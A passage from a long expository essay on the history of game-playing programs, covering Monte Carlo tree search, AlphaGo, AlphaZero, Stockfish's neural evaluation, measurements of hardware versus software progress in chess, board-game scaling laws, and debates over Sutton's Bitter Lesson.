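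Feng-hsiung Hsu was the notable exception. In 2007 he proposed to conquer Go with Deep Blue's methods and expected a champion-level machine within ten years, according to Reliable Plant's *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game*. In *Cracking Go*, on Slashdot, prostoalex quoted his "gut feeling" that a trillion positions per second would be enough. With perfect move ordering and three minutes per move, such a machine would search about 12 ply, roughly Deep Blue's depth in chess. A champion-level machine did arrive within ten years, but it used a different method. Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?* had replied to Hsu that Monte Carlo search was obviously the most promising direction.

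### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo programs don't need a conventional evaluation function. To judge a position, the program plays many games from it to the end, choosing moves more or less at random, and counts how many each side wins. Finished games of Go are easy to score. A single random game gives almost no information about the position, but the average over thousands is a usable estimate.

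Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programmers developed around 2006, uses these results to decide where to look next. In the common version, called UCT, the program picks the move with the highest value of

w/n + c × √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of games it has tried with that move, w is how many of them it won, N is the total number of games from the position and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well and the second favours moves that the program has hardly tried. Suppose that move A has won 48 of 80 games and move B 10 of 20. With c = 1, A scores 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and B scores 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98, so the program tries B next, although A has the better record. If B keeps losing, its score drops and the program goes back to A. Over time the tree grows deep along the good moves and stays shallow elsewhere.

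In August 2009 the program Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, a top professional, in an even game on a small nine-by-nine board. Its developers wrote in IEEE Spectrum (2014) that it "knew nothing about the game beyond the basic rules". Fotland's remark had seemed to rule out such a success for search. But Fuego examined most moves only briefly, so its search was not brute force in the chess sense.

Knowledge soon helped Monte Carlo programs as well. Programmers made the random games more realistic by adding patterns learned from human play. A Monte Carlo program for another game, Lines of Action, used a two-ply search to choose each move in its simulated games. The search more than halved the number of games the program could simulate, but the new version still scored about 60 percent against earlier ones.

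Progress slowed on the full board. According to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, Crazy Stone, a leading Monte Carlo program, lost a no-handicap match to the amateur Franz-Jozef Dickhut in 2014, though it won the first game.

### AlphaGo

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks to Monte Carlo tree search. One network suggested likely moves, which reduced the number that the program had to consider. It learned from millions of positions in human games and then improved through self-play. Another network, trained on self-play games, estimated who would win and so supplied the evaluation function that Go programs had lacked.

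In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), which announced the result, says that experts had predicted at least another ten years before a computer could beat one of the world's elite professionals. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who was one of them, by 4–1 that March. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, and that October DeepMind described a version that had learned entirely from self-play. (Its successor AlphaZero also learned chess.)

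Neither side of the dispute had described a program like AlphaGo. DeCoste wrote in 1997 that Go's complexity seemed certain to protect it from brute force, and he was right about full-width search. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, the kind of selectivity Shannon and Simon had wanted. But it got its judgement from training on fast hardware, so nobody had to write down 1,100 patterns. Wilkins correctly expected Go to encourage machine learning, but if he thought a winning program would have to be symbolic, he was wrong.

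### When more search paid

The computation needed for an extra ply differs greatly between the games. In this table the checkers figure comes from Chinook's faster machine and the Othello figure from Buro's comparison. The Go figure assumes perfect move ordering, and the backgammon figure assumes no cut-offs.

| Game | Work per extra ply | Doublings of speed per ply | Evaluation in the leading program |
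|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 3.2 times | 1.7 | tuned by hand |
| Othello | 3.2 times | 1.7 | fitted to self-play positions |
| Chess, to 1997 | 6 times | 2.6 | mostly set by hand |
| Go | 16 times | 4.0 | learned from human games and self-play |
| Backgammon | 420 times | 8.7 | learned from self-play |

Deep search helped most in games where players had few moves to choose from. Branching factor can't be the whole explanation, though, because backgammon's is by far the highest, and a program reached the top level there almost twenty years before one did in Go. Tesauro could train a good evaluation function on the computers of the early 1990s, and with it a very shallow search was enough. Go programs had many moves to search and no quick way to evaluate positions well. They began to gain a lot from extra computation only when simulated games gave them a passable way to judge positions.

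More search also depended on an exact simulator, which let the program compute the position each move would lead to. A 19-ply search in checkers relies on 19 such steps in a row. If a program predicted each step correctly only 95 percent of the time, it would get the whole line right just 38 percent of the time, and less often if it searched deeper. Learning from self-play also needs the simulator, since the program has to play millions of games by the correct rules. All five games have one, so they can't show how well search or self-play would work without it.

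## Later measurements of hardware, software and learned evaluation

Running an old program on a faster computer, or slowing a new one down, can separate the effect of speed from that of better software. From about 2013, researchers used such runs, along with decades of published ratings, to estimate how much of the progress had come from hardware. Meanwhile, programmers were abandoning hand-written evaluation functions, and by 2024 the strongest chess program no longer contained any hand-written evaluation.

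### Estimates from the rating lists

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that the best chess programs had gained around 50 rating points a year for four decades. Her estimates of how much of this gain came from hardware were very noisy but consistent with about half.

Levy and Newborn had credited hardware with much more. By their account, the best programs gained 200 points for each extra ply that faster machines allowed between 1978 and 1989. Grace objected that this would mean 11 years of work on software had contributed roughly nothing. Software clearly did improve in a later period, since on equal hardware Rybka 4.1 was rated about 200 points above Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006.

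Grace used a change of test computers as a rough natural experiment. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which ranks programs by playing them against one another, moved to machines with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. The average program gained 120 points. Grace subtracted the gains she estimated from another rating list for the extra cores and the operating system, which left between 0 and 30 points for the doubled processor speed. Newborn's rule would have predicted 100, and the rule of thumb on chess forums was 60.

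Ratings at the top of the same list are harder to interpret. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* shows the leader's rating rising in nearly a straight line from 1984 to 2018, except for a jump in 2008 equal to about four years' progress. A new program, Rybka 3, took the lead just as the hardware changed. Ratings on two other lists, which had kept their old computers, also jumped when Rybka 3 appeared, though by less. Only this comparison allowed Grace to tell that both the program and the hardware mattered.

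Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, took a statistical approach. (This is Neil Thompson, not Ken Thompson of Belle.) They collected the ratings and computing power of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and fitted a line:

rating = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(computing power)

A tenfold increase in computing power was therefore associated with a gain of 242 points, or 73 points per doubling. For 104 results by Go programs since 1990, the gain per tenfold increase was almost the same, at 246 points. Computing power accounted for 88 percent of the variation in chess ratings and 49 percent in Go. The team attributed the remaining 12 percent in chess to other factors, such as better algorithms.

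That last step doesn't follow, because software improved over the same years as hardware. Suppose a tenfold increase in speed adds 120 points, and better software adds another 120 in the time hardware takes to become ten times faster. The fitted line will then rise by 240 points per tenfold increase, and computing power will seem to account for nearly all the variation, although it caused only half the gain. Heinz's matches suggest that something like this happened, since Fritz 6 at 12 ply gained the equivalent of only 113 to 176 points per tenfold increase in speed.

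Thompson and colleagues knew that a fitted line can't establish causes, so they relied on earlier experiments by specialists in each field. They noted that chess since 1997 might be an exception. The experiments show that more computing power makes a program stronger, but not that it caused 88 percent of the improvement.

### Modern programs at old speeds

A more direct method is to slow a modern program down until it plays no better than an old champion. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, did this with Stockfish 8, a program from 2016. He ran about 10,000 games among Stockfish, slower copies of it and a series of older programs, and concluded that Stockfish running on a 486, an ordinary desktop computer of 1994, would have matched Kasparov.

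He repeated the work a year later so that others could check it, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. This time he halved the number of positions that Stockfish could examine per move, again and again. Here are the results for every third halving:

| Positions per move | Rating | Loss from an eightfold slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | |
| 2.2 million | 3240 | 62 |
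| 273,000 | 3030 | 210 |
| 34,000 | 2716 | 314 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 813 |

By these figures, Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's level of about 2850 when it searches about 80,000 positions per move. Deep Blue searched nearly 300,000 times as many. Even if that ratio is ten times too high, better software had made up for a very large reduction in the number of positions searched. The error could be that large because the two programs count positions differently and Hippke's ratings come from games between programs.

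Turning this into a date is harder. In the second version, a home computer of 1997 was fast enough for Stockfish 8 to match Kasparov, while the PC programs people had at the time didn't reach that level until about 2006. Hippke took this to mean that hardware led software by about ten years. But he also listed a 386 from 1989 that could run Stockfish at 1,000 positions per second. At three minutes per move, it would search 180,000 positions, which should be more than enough according to the table. He warned that the speeds he assigned to each year could be off by a factor of a few, and that old machines had little memory.

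Much of the lost speed also made little difference. In the upper part of the table, Stockfish loses only 62 points when slowed eightfold. Heinz found the same flattening with Fritz 6, but over a much narrower range.

### Old programs at modern speeds

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered prizes of up to $10,000 for running the experiment in both directions. One test would measure how little computing power a new program needs to beat an old one on the old one's hardware, and the other would measure how much an old program needs to beat a new one on modern hardware. He expected different answers because programmers tune software for the computers they have, so some of its apparent improvement would be adaptation to bigger machines.

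Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, first matched Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, against Stockfish 14 on a modern computer. Stockfish won all 1,000 games. This shows that Stockfish was much stronger, but not by how much, since a program that loses every game could be 1,000 rating points behind or 2,000.

So he chose a smaller gap. Stockfish 3 dates from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021, and a good desktop processor became about eight times faster between those years. He found that:

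1. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computing power as Stockfish 13 to play equally well.
2. With eight times as much, it gained 189 points.
3. On an independent rating list, Stockfish 13 was 379 points ahead. In the developers' own matches between versions of Stockfish, it was 631 points ahead.

Hippke divided 189 by each of the two gaps and concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50 percent of the progress. This seems too high, because both gaps compare the two versions at equal speed and so measure only the gain from software. Adding the gain from hardware to the gap on the independent list gives a total of 379 + 189 = 568 points, of which hardware supplied a third. Counting in doublings of speed gives a similar share, 38 percent, since the software was worth five doublings (a 32-fold increase) and the hardware contributed three.

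All of these games were fast, with 30 seconds or less per side, and Hippke only assumed that the result holds at slower speeds. His third result was that matches between versions of one program gave a gap two-thirds larger than games against a mixture of opponents, which supports an older suspicion that self-play exaggerates gains.

### Why the order matters

In the Stockfish calculation, I have added two gains as if they were independent, and they usually aren't. Made-up ratings for two programs on two machines show the difficulty:

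| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2400 | 2700 |
| New program | 2800 | 3000 |

The total gain is 600 points. Upgrading the machine first adds 300 points, and the new program then adds another 300, so hardware and software each account for half. Upgrading the program first adds 400 points, and the new machine then adds only 200, so software accounts for two-thirds. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the new machine adds 100 fewer points to the new program than to the old one. No fact about chess determines whether hardware or software should get credit for those 100 points, so averaging the two answers is only a convention.

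In Hippke's table, an eightfold speed-up is worth 813 points to Stockfish 8 at the bottom of the speed range and 62 at the top. Hardware will therefore get most of the credit if it improves first, while programs are still slow, and will seem to have contributed little if a better program has already made the easy gains.

Sometimes one of the four boxes is empty. A commenter on Christiano's post gave the example of KataGo, a Go program with a neural network. Running on a single processor core and looking at just one position per move, it plays like a strong amateur, which older programs could not do even on large clusters of computers. This gain is hard to attribute to software alone, because nobody could have trained the network on the computers of the 1990s. The estimates so far count only the computing power a program needs to play, not the computing power it took to make.

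### AlphaZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) described AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned its whole chess evaluation function from games against itself. It started from random play, with no chess knowledge beyond the rules.

It uses one neural network, which takes a position and produces two outputs. One is v, the expected result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The other is p, a probability for each legal move. A Monte Carlo tree search uses p to decide which moves to explore and v to judge the positions it reaches, and produces its own, better set of move probabilities, π. The program plays whole games against itself this way. Then it adjusts the network to reduce

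(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is how the game ended. The first term is the error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search. The third keeps the network's weights, θ, from growing too large.

In effect, the network learns to predict, without searching, what the search would have found. The next search uses the improved network and looks further ahead, so the network can learn more from it. Samuel's checkers program had learned from its own search in a similar way.

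AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games and another 64 to train the network. It overtook Stockfish 8 after four hours, or about 20,000 chip-hours of self-play. Using a machine with four such chips, AlphaZero then won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the other 72. Its score of 64 percent corresponds to a lead of 100 rating points. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish 70 million, almost 900 times as many.

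Chess programmers objected to the conditions of Stockfish's match against AlphaZero. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads but had only one gigabyte of memory for its table of positions already seen, which it would have filled many times over in each search. Both programs had exactly one minute for every move, so Stockfish couldn't save time on easy moves for hard ones, as it does in tournaments. Stockfish also had no opening book, and a newer version was already available. The memory limit may have mattered less than people assumed, since Hippke later put the effect of table size at a few points, at least in fast games. The two machines were also hard to compare, because AlphaZero's chips do neural-network arithmetic very fast and would be no use to Stockfish.

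DeepMind answered most of the objections with a 1,000-game match, published in *Science* in December 2018. Stockfish had 44 processor cores, a 32-gigabyte hash table, and three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Its lead was only about 50 Elo points, but over so many games it can't be luck.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, calls AlphaZero the first to show that a program could be both general and strong. The same method and settings also produced champion-level programs for Go and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero was general only in a narrow sense, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game and gave each one the exact rules.

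Silver and colleagues gave both programs more thinking time and found that AlphaZero, which used a network to choose which moves to search, gained more from it than Stockfish, which used alpha-beta. This was evidence against the common belief that alpha-beta was the better search method for chess. Selective search had failed in the 1970s because the rules for choosing moves were poor.

### Stockfish adopts a small network

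In August 2020, Stockfish's developers replaced most of its evaluation function with a small neural network of a kind that Yu Nasu had invented for shogi in 2018. They kept alpha-beta search instead of switching to AlphaZero's design. In their tests, the network added about 80 to 100 rating points, although the program searched fewer positions per second.

A large network would have slowed Stockfish far too much. Nasu's design is fast because consecutive positions in a search are nearly identical. The input to the network is a long list of possible facts, each saying that a certain piece stands on a certain square while the king stands on another. Most are false at any moment, and the first layer simply adds up a column of weights for each true one. Suppose there are 30 pieces besides the kings and each column has 256 numbers. Starting from nothing takes 30 × 256 = 7,680 additions. But an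 ordinary move makes one fact false and another true, so the program can subtract one column and add one, which takes 512. (When a king moves, the program has to start again for that side.)

According to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), Stockfish's developers trained the network on position values from an earlier version of Stockfish that used human rules of thumb. Those values came from Stockfish's search, so the network absorbed human chess knowledge that search had corrected. Later networks also learned from data produced by Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project built on AlphaZero's published method and Stockfish's main rival in the finals of computer tournaments.

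The developers' release notes give a gain for each new version, usually as an upper figure from matches against the previous one:

| Version | Gain, up to | Change to the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 | 50 over version 15 | new network, further use of Leela's data |
| Stockfish 16.1 | 27 over version 16 | last hand-written evaluation removed |
| Stockfish 17 | 46 over version 16 | |
| Stockfish 17.1 | 20 over version 17 | |
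| Stockfish 18 | 46 over version 17 | inputs for threats between pieces |
| Stockfish 19 | 44 over version 18 | new network, redundant threat inputs removed |

Stockfish 18 came out in January 2026 and version 19 later that year. The gains from version 15 to version 19 add up to as much as 186 rating points, though Hippke's comparison suggests that they would be smaller against a mixed field of opponents. Stockfish has thus kept improving long after programs surpassed people. Thompson, Ge and Manso put its 2021 rating 665 points above the highest that any human has reached, but the exact figure means little because the human and computer rating scales share few games.

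The leading program of 2026 is therefore a hybrid. On the best hardware, Stockfish 18 examines more than 500 million positions per second, about four times Deep Blue's average, and evaluates them with a network that no person could have written. People still contribute, since someone decided that threats would be a useful input to the network. Hsu had wanted experts to play this role in 1991.

### Strong play with almost no search

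Stockfish and AlphaZero both combine a network with a search, so their results don't show how well the network would play by itself. Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by training networks to choose moves without searching. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend a twentieth of a second on every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of how likely a move was to win. The largest network, with 270 million adjustable weights, learned to predict these estimates. It scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score.

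The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It couldn't have done this from memory, because almost every game soon reaches a position nobody has played before. It also solved 95.4 percent of a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33 percent of their starting positions were in the training data. AlphaZero solved 95.6 percent with search.

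Its results against other programs were much worse. The team also held a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela, each with and without search. "Without search" here means that the program looks at the position after each legal move and no further. The ratings are on a separate scale from those of human players:

| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 2299 | |
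| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | | 2935 |

A search of only 400 simulations per move raised AlphaZero's rating by 478 points and Leela's by 440. Even the best networks still need search to compete with other programs.

The network was rated 2895 against people but 2299 against programs, and the gap has several possible explanations. People often resign lost positions, while programs play on and give the network more chances to make mistakes. A chess master who looked at the network's games found occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more reliably. People and programs also rarely play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may not be comparable.

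The claim that the network plays without search also needs a small qualification. In completely won positions, the network rated several moves as equally good and sometimes switched between plans without finishing the game. When it rated all of its top five moves at least 99 percent likely to win, the team used Stockfish to confirm this and choose among them. This shouldn't affect how the network reaches a winning position, but it does help the network convert one.

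Levinson's Morph, which searched only one ply, was an early attempt at this kind of design. The researchers who favoured knowledge were right that evaluation could be far better than it was, and that a program with good enough judgement could play very well while examining very few positions. Those who expected to get this judgement from experts were wrong. Ruoss and colleagues' network plays without searching because it was trained on the results of Stockfish's searches, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor, or about 24 years.

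The researchers who favoured speed did not predict this either. Most of them expected faster computers to search deeper during a game, with evaluation playing a smaller part. Instead, much of the computation went into producing an evaluation function before the game. Knowledge of chess still helps in producing one. According to Ruoss and colleagues, the Leela team's own networks of similar size are stronger and need less computation because the team adapted them to chess.

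### Trading training for search

When computation can improve either the network or the search, a programmer has to decide how to divide it between them. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much computation on one could replace computation on the other in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex suits the experiment because enlarging the board makes the game harder, and because a program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to nine by nine, which gives an absolute standard.

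Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from three by three to nine by nine. He saved 2,800 versions at various stages of training and played about 700 million games. On each board, extra computing power at first made no difference to the best versions, which played at random. Their rating then climbed by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, until they reached perfect play. Each step up in board size multiplied the computing power needed for perfect play by seven.

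Playing strength rose so regularly with computing power that results on small boards predicted those on larger ones. A gain of 500 points per tenfold increase in computing power is about 150 per doubling, and Jones noted that a program with twice its opponent's computing power wins about two games in three. The odds are the same in a game where each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins, if one player draws twice as many as the other. Jones suggested that a program might similarly collect a pool of strategies during training, in proportion to the computing power spent, but he acknowledged that the match could be a coincidence.

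He then varied how much the trained networks could search during play on the nine-by-nine board. With ten times as much training, a network could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, down to a minimum of a single position. For example, a program that needed 64 positions per move would then need only about 4.

Whether it is worth making depends on how often the program will play. If training costs T and all its play costs P, ten times the training is cheaper when

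10T + P/15 < T + P

which means that P must be more than about 9.6 times T. A program that plays one match should therefore search more, while one that millions of people will use should train more. Deep Blue's builders had no such choice, because extra computation couldn't improve an evaluation function they were setting by hand.

### Scaling laws for AlphaZero's method

Jones had shown that the curve was regular in one game. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, looked for the same regularity in Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to get five in a row and rotate a quarter of the board each turn. They trained networks of many sizes, again by AlphaZero's method, and compared their ratings. If program i has computing power Cᵢ for training and program j has Cⱼ, they found that i's expected score is

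E = 1/(1 + (Cⱼ/Cᵢ)^α)

with α = 0.55 in both games. Put in twice the computing power and the expected score is 0.59, a lead of 66 points. This is the familiar rating formula with computing power in it. It means that every doubling of training adds the same number of points, so Gillogly's technology curve would be a straight line, until the program approaches perfect play.

The agreement between the games is surprising because Connect Four has at most 7 moves in a position and Pentago has up to 288. In full-width search, an extra ply would take far more computation in Pentago, yet each doubling of training improved play by the same amount in both games. But α isn't a universal constant. Neumann and Gros calculated that Jones's results for Hex imply an α of about 1.3, and they couldn't say whether the game or the shape of the networks was responsible for the difference. Chess may also give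 a flatter curve than any of these games, since strong programs draw so often.

They also measured what happens when only the size of the network changes and every network gets as much training as it can use. Strength then rises with an exponent of about 0.88. Combining the two results tells a programmer how large a network to train:

best size ∝ C^(0.55/0.88) = C^0.62

Neumann and Gros found that with ten times the computing power, the best network is about four times as large. By this standard, AlphaZero's network was much too small for the training it received, but they were extrapolating a long way from small networks and simpler games.

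In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found that in checkers and in Oware, an African board game, playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. At least in Oware, the programs had not reached perfect play, since different training settings produced stronger ones.

They explain this by how often each position comes up in training. In Connect Four, every game passes through the same few early positions and then branches out, so early positions are common and late ones rare. The networks learn the common positions best, even though these are the hardest to solve by search. Checkers and Oware games also branch out, but then converge on a fairly small set of endings, so some late positions are among the most common. The largest networks got better at these late positions, which matter little to the result, and worse at the early positions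 where games are decided.

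## The bitter lesson and disputes over the chess history

In March 2019, fifteen months after DeepMind announced AlphaZero, the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton published a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton (2019) argued that, in artificial intelligence, general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin", and used computer chess as his first example.

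### Sutton's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so researchers will have far more of it in slightly longer than a typical research project takes.
2. Most researchers work as if the amount were fixed. They build in what people know about the problem, which always helps in the short term.
3. In the long run the gains from built-in knowledge level off, and the knowledge can even hold back further progress.
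4. The breakthrough eventually comes from search and learning, which seem to keep improving however much computation they are given.

*The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* supports the second step. The 2026 paper argues that explicit rules became central to computing because scarce computation forced people to simplify. Mac Hack is a good example, since it was too slow to look five ply ahead without chess knowledge.

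The argument depends on its third step. Suppose some piece of chess knowledge adds 100 rating points and each doubling of speed adds 60. If speed doubles every 18 months, a program without the knowledge makes up the 100 points in two and a half years. But a program with the knowledge can also run on the faster computer and will still be 100 points ahead. Cheaper computation is a reason not to add knowledge only if the knowledge loses value as speed rises, gets in the way of better methods, or takes time that programmers could have used better. Sutton believes that it tends to get in the way, and he adds that time spent on one approach is time not spent on the other.

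Sutton finds the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He writes that the chess methods that beat Kasparov "were based on massive, deep search", which dismayed most computer-chess researchers because they had pursued methods based on human understanding of the game. He calls these researchers "not good losers" and says they objected that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played.

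Other writers have repeated this history. Econlib's *learning the bitter lesson in 2026* (2026) says that brute-force search triumphed over knowledge-based approaches. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) attributes the strength of chess programs mainly to "brute-force computation over large datasets". This describes Deep Blue poorly, because people set most of its evaluation weights by hand.

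### Who lost in 1997?

Sutton's claim about the majority of computer-chess researchers is probably wrong. Full-width programs had dominated competition since the 1970s, and Hsu wrote in 1999 that all modern chess machines were clones of Chess 4.5 "in one way or another". In 1991 Levinson told the panel he chaired that full-width search with extensions had been so successful "that little else has been tried". Marsland and Björnsson, writing shortly before the 1997 match, said that most research had been on search and that questions about knowledge had been "largely neglected". Nobody polled the field, but these researchers were complaining that too few of their colleagues worked on knowledge.

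The competitive programmers were not obviously dismayed either. Schaeffer and Plaat reported that most of the computer-chess community had not expected Deep Blue to win yet, and said that its builders deserved the whole community's "hearty congratulations". But Schaeffer and Plaat also thought that Kasparov had played the better chess, and that the victory was minor compared with the real-world problems AI researchers were trying to solve.

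Sutton's description fits the wider field of artificial intelligence better. In 1991 Marsland wrote that AI researchers were still reluctant to accept that deeper search could more than make up for a lack of knowledge, although almost every method the field's reputable experts had proposed for chess had failed. Shortly before the 1997 match, Levinson called Deep Blue a wonderful piece of engineering but "a long way from artificial intelligence". In UCSC's *Deep Blue Inspires Deep Thinking About Artificial Intelligence By Computer Scientist*, he explained that it lacked autonomy and could not adapt.

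IBM said on its own website that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, objected that alpha-beta search with an evaluation function was one of the oldest techniques in artificial intelligence. He suspected that IBM was avoiding the label because the field had a bad reputation, partly from repeatedly promising a computer champion within ten years. He also complained that successful branches of artificial intelligence tended to break away, leaving the field with its failures.

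Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, had told his students in 1996 that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted that he had been wrong. He thought Deep Blue was too narrow to be intelligent, since it couldn't recognise a chess piece or pick one up, but he rejected the popular complaint that it searched "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent. If a grandmaster unconsciously compares a position with 10,000 others, a computer that does the same thing openly will look just as blind as Deep Blue.

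Herbert Simon had argued for selective programs since the 1950s. After the 1996 match, he conceded that he had not foreseen that brute force would bring computers level with people, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He was still willing to call what Deep Blue did thinking, because it combined brute force with selectivity.

### How simple was Deep Blue?

Sutton also calls the winning approach "simpler". That is fair if he means simpler than Botvinnik's PIONEER, but Deep Blue was much more complicated than Belle. Campbell and colleagues list five factors in Deep Blue's success. The chess chip, the parallel machine and the search extensions mainly improved search, while the evaluation function and the database of grandmaster games supplied knowledge.

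In his notes on Sutton's essay, the physicist Michael Nielsen gives an example of how detailed this knowledge was. A rook is worth more on an open file, where no pawn blocks its path. Deep Blue gave the rook about half the usual bonus if the pawn in its way might capture an enemy pawn and so clear the file. Deep Blue's builders thought this rule was critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Nielsen concludes that the machine was a triumph of expert knowledge as well as search.

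Hsu's account of the preparations supports him. One of Hsu's original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. By 1996 Deep Blue was 300 to 600 times as fast as Belle, and it lost to Kasparov, who found its weaknesses and won the last two games easily. Hsu concluded that speed alone "apparently didn't suffice". Before the rematch, more work on the software could have made the machine two to four times as fast, but the team spent that time on chess knowledge. At 40 to 80 rating points per doubling of speed, the team gave up 40 to 160 points, presumably because it expected to gain more from knowledge.

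How much the knowledge contributed is harder to say. Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997), in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*, offered opposite explanations in the two halves of one article. Yasser Seirawan, a grandmaster who commented on the match, credited "brute calculating ability". Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata credited knowledge. They put Deep Blue's effective branching factor at four or five, so doubling its speed since 1996 had added only

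log 2 / log 4.5 = 0.46 ply

Yet every grandmaster watching, they wrote, had noticed a change in how it played. They inferred that most of the improvement came from knowledge.

The half-ply calculation is sound, but the match results are weak evidence that Deep Blue improved greatly between the matches. It scored 2 points out of 6 in 1996 and 3½ in 1997. Allowing for the draws, the difference is about 1.2 standard errors, so it could easily be luck. Seirawan also thought Kasparov had prepared badly for the rematch. Better evidence for Simon and Munakata is that Hsu, who began as an enthusiast for speed, came to a similar view.

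They also predicted that, in a system with enough knowledge, recognising familiar situations would gradually replace speed and brute force, and that programs would have to learn the patterns for themselves because people couldn't program them all. This has held up better than Simon's forecast of 1958. Neural networks now do most of the evaluation in strong chess programs, although the strongest programs all still use search.

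### McCarthy's racing fruit flies

John McCarthy's reaction was closest to the one Sutton describes. In *AI as Sport*, a book review published in *Science* a month after the match, McCarthy (1997) recalled that the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed to study heredity. McCarthy complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had concentrated on "breeding racing Drosophila", which would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies.

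McCarthy held this view before the defeat. In a draft, he wrote that chess programming had taken on the character of a sport and a business (McCarthy, 1989). He made his correct ten-year forecast the same year, so he expected brute force to win but thought it would teach researchers too little.

McCarthy named three abilities that tournament programs did without but harder problems would require: selecting promising moves, reasoning by analogy, and dividing a position into parts. An early Soviet program could use analogy to reject a move because a similar move had failed in a similar position, while the programs of 1997 spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times each. To illustrate dividing a position into parts, McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He thought that people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess because they would analyse each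 area separately, but that existing programs would be unable to search deeply.

That last claim is somewhat exaggerated. If the wider board had four times as many legal moves, perfect move ordering would give an effective branching factor of about 12 instead of 6. With the 23 billion positions that Deep Blue examined in three minutes, a program would reach nearly 10 ply instead of about 13. It would be much weaker but would still search almost as deeply as Deep Thought did on an ordinary board.

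McCarthy proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, such as one second per move on identical personal computers, to make chess useful to science again. He believed programs could play at champion level with vastly less computation than Deep Blue used, and Hippke's experiments with Stockfish later showed that he was right. Programmers achieved this without his tournaments, because ordinary competition also rewarded efficiency.

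He was half right about Go. He said that Go programs would have to select which moves to examine, and AlphaGo did. He also said that dividing the board into parts was "absolutely necessary", but nobody programmed AlphaGo to do that, although its networks may have learned something similar. This doesn't answer his main complaint, because people can build a winning program without learning much about how thinking works.

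### The human work that remains

About a week after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that learned systems still depend on a lot of human ingenuity. His main example was the convolutional network, then the standard design for recognising images. People design it to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture. He thought a network that had to learn this would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the training method, and assemble and label the examples. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to move human work from one place to another and then stop counting it.

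Sutton had already allowed for some of this. He mentions convolution and "certain kinds of invariances" as the only such notions that modern vision networks use. The two men therefore disagree more about how much people should build in, and how much credit those built-in parts deserve, than about whether people should build in anything at all.

The chess evidence partly supports both sides. Stockfish's developers still decide what information its network receives, and the Leela team got stronger networks with less computation by adapting them to chess. But DeepMind could use AlphaZero's design for chess, shogi and Go, while Deep Blue's 8,000 features worked only for chess. Human work has moved, as Brooks said, but some of it now goes into designs that can be reused.

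*The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) raises the related objection that a system can also take in human knowledge through its training data. Sutton has said it is an open question whether language models are a case of his lesson. In games, researchers can check how much the human data matters because the rules determine who won. DeepMind trained the first AlphaGo partly on human games and a later version without any.

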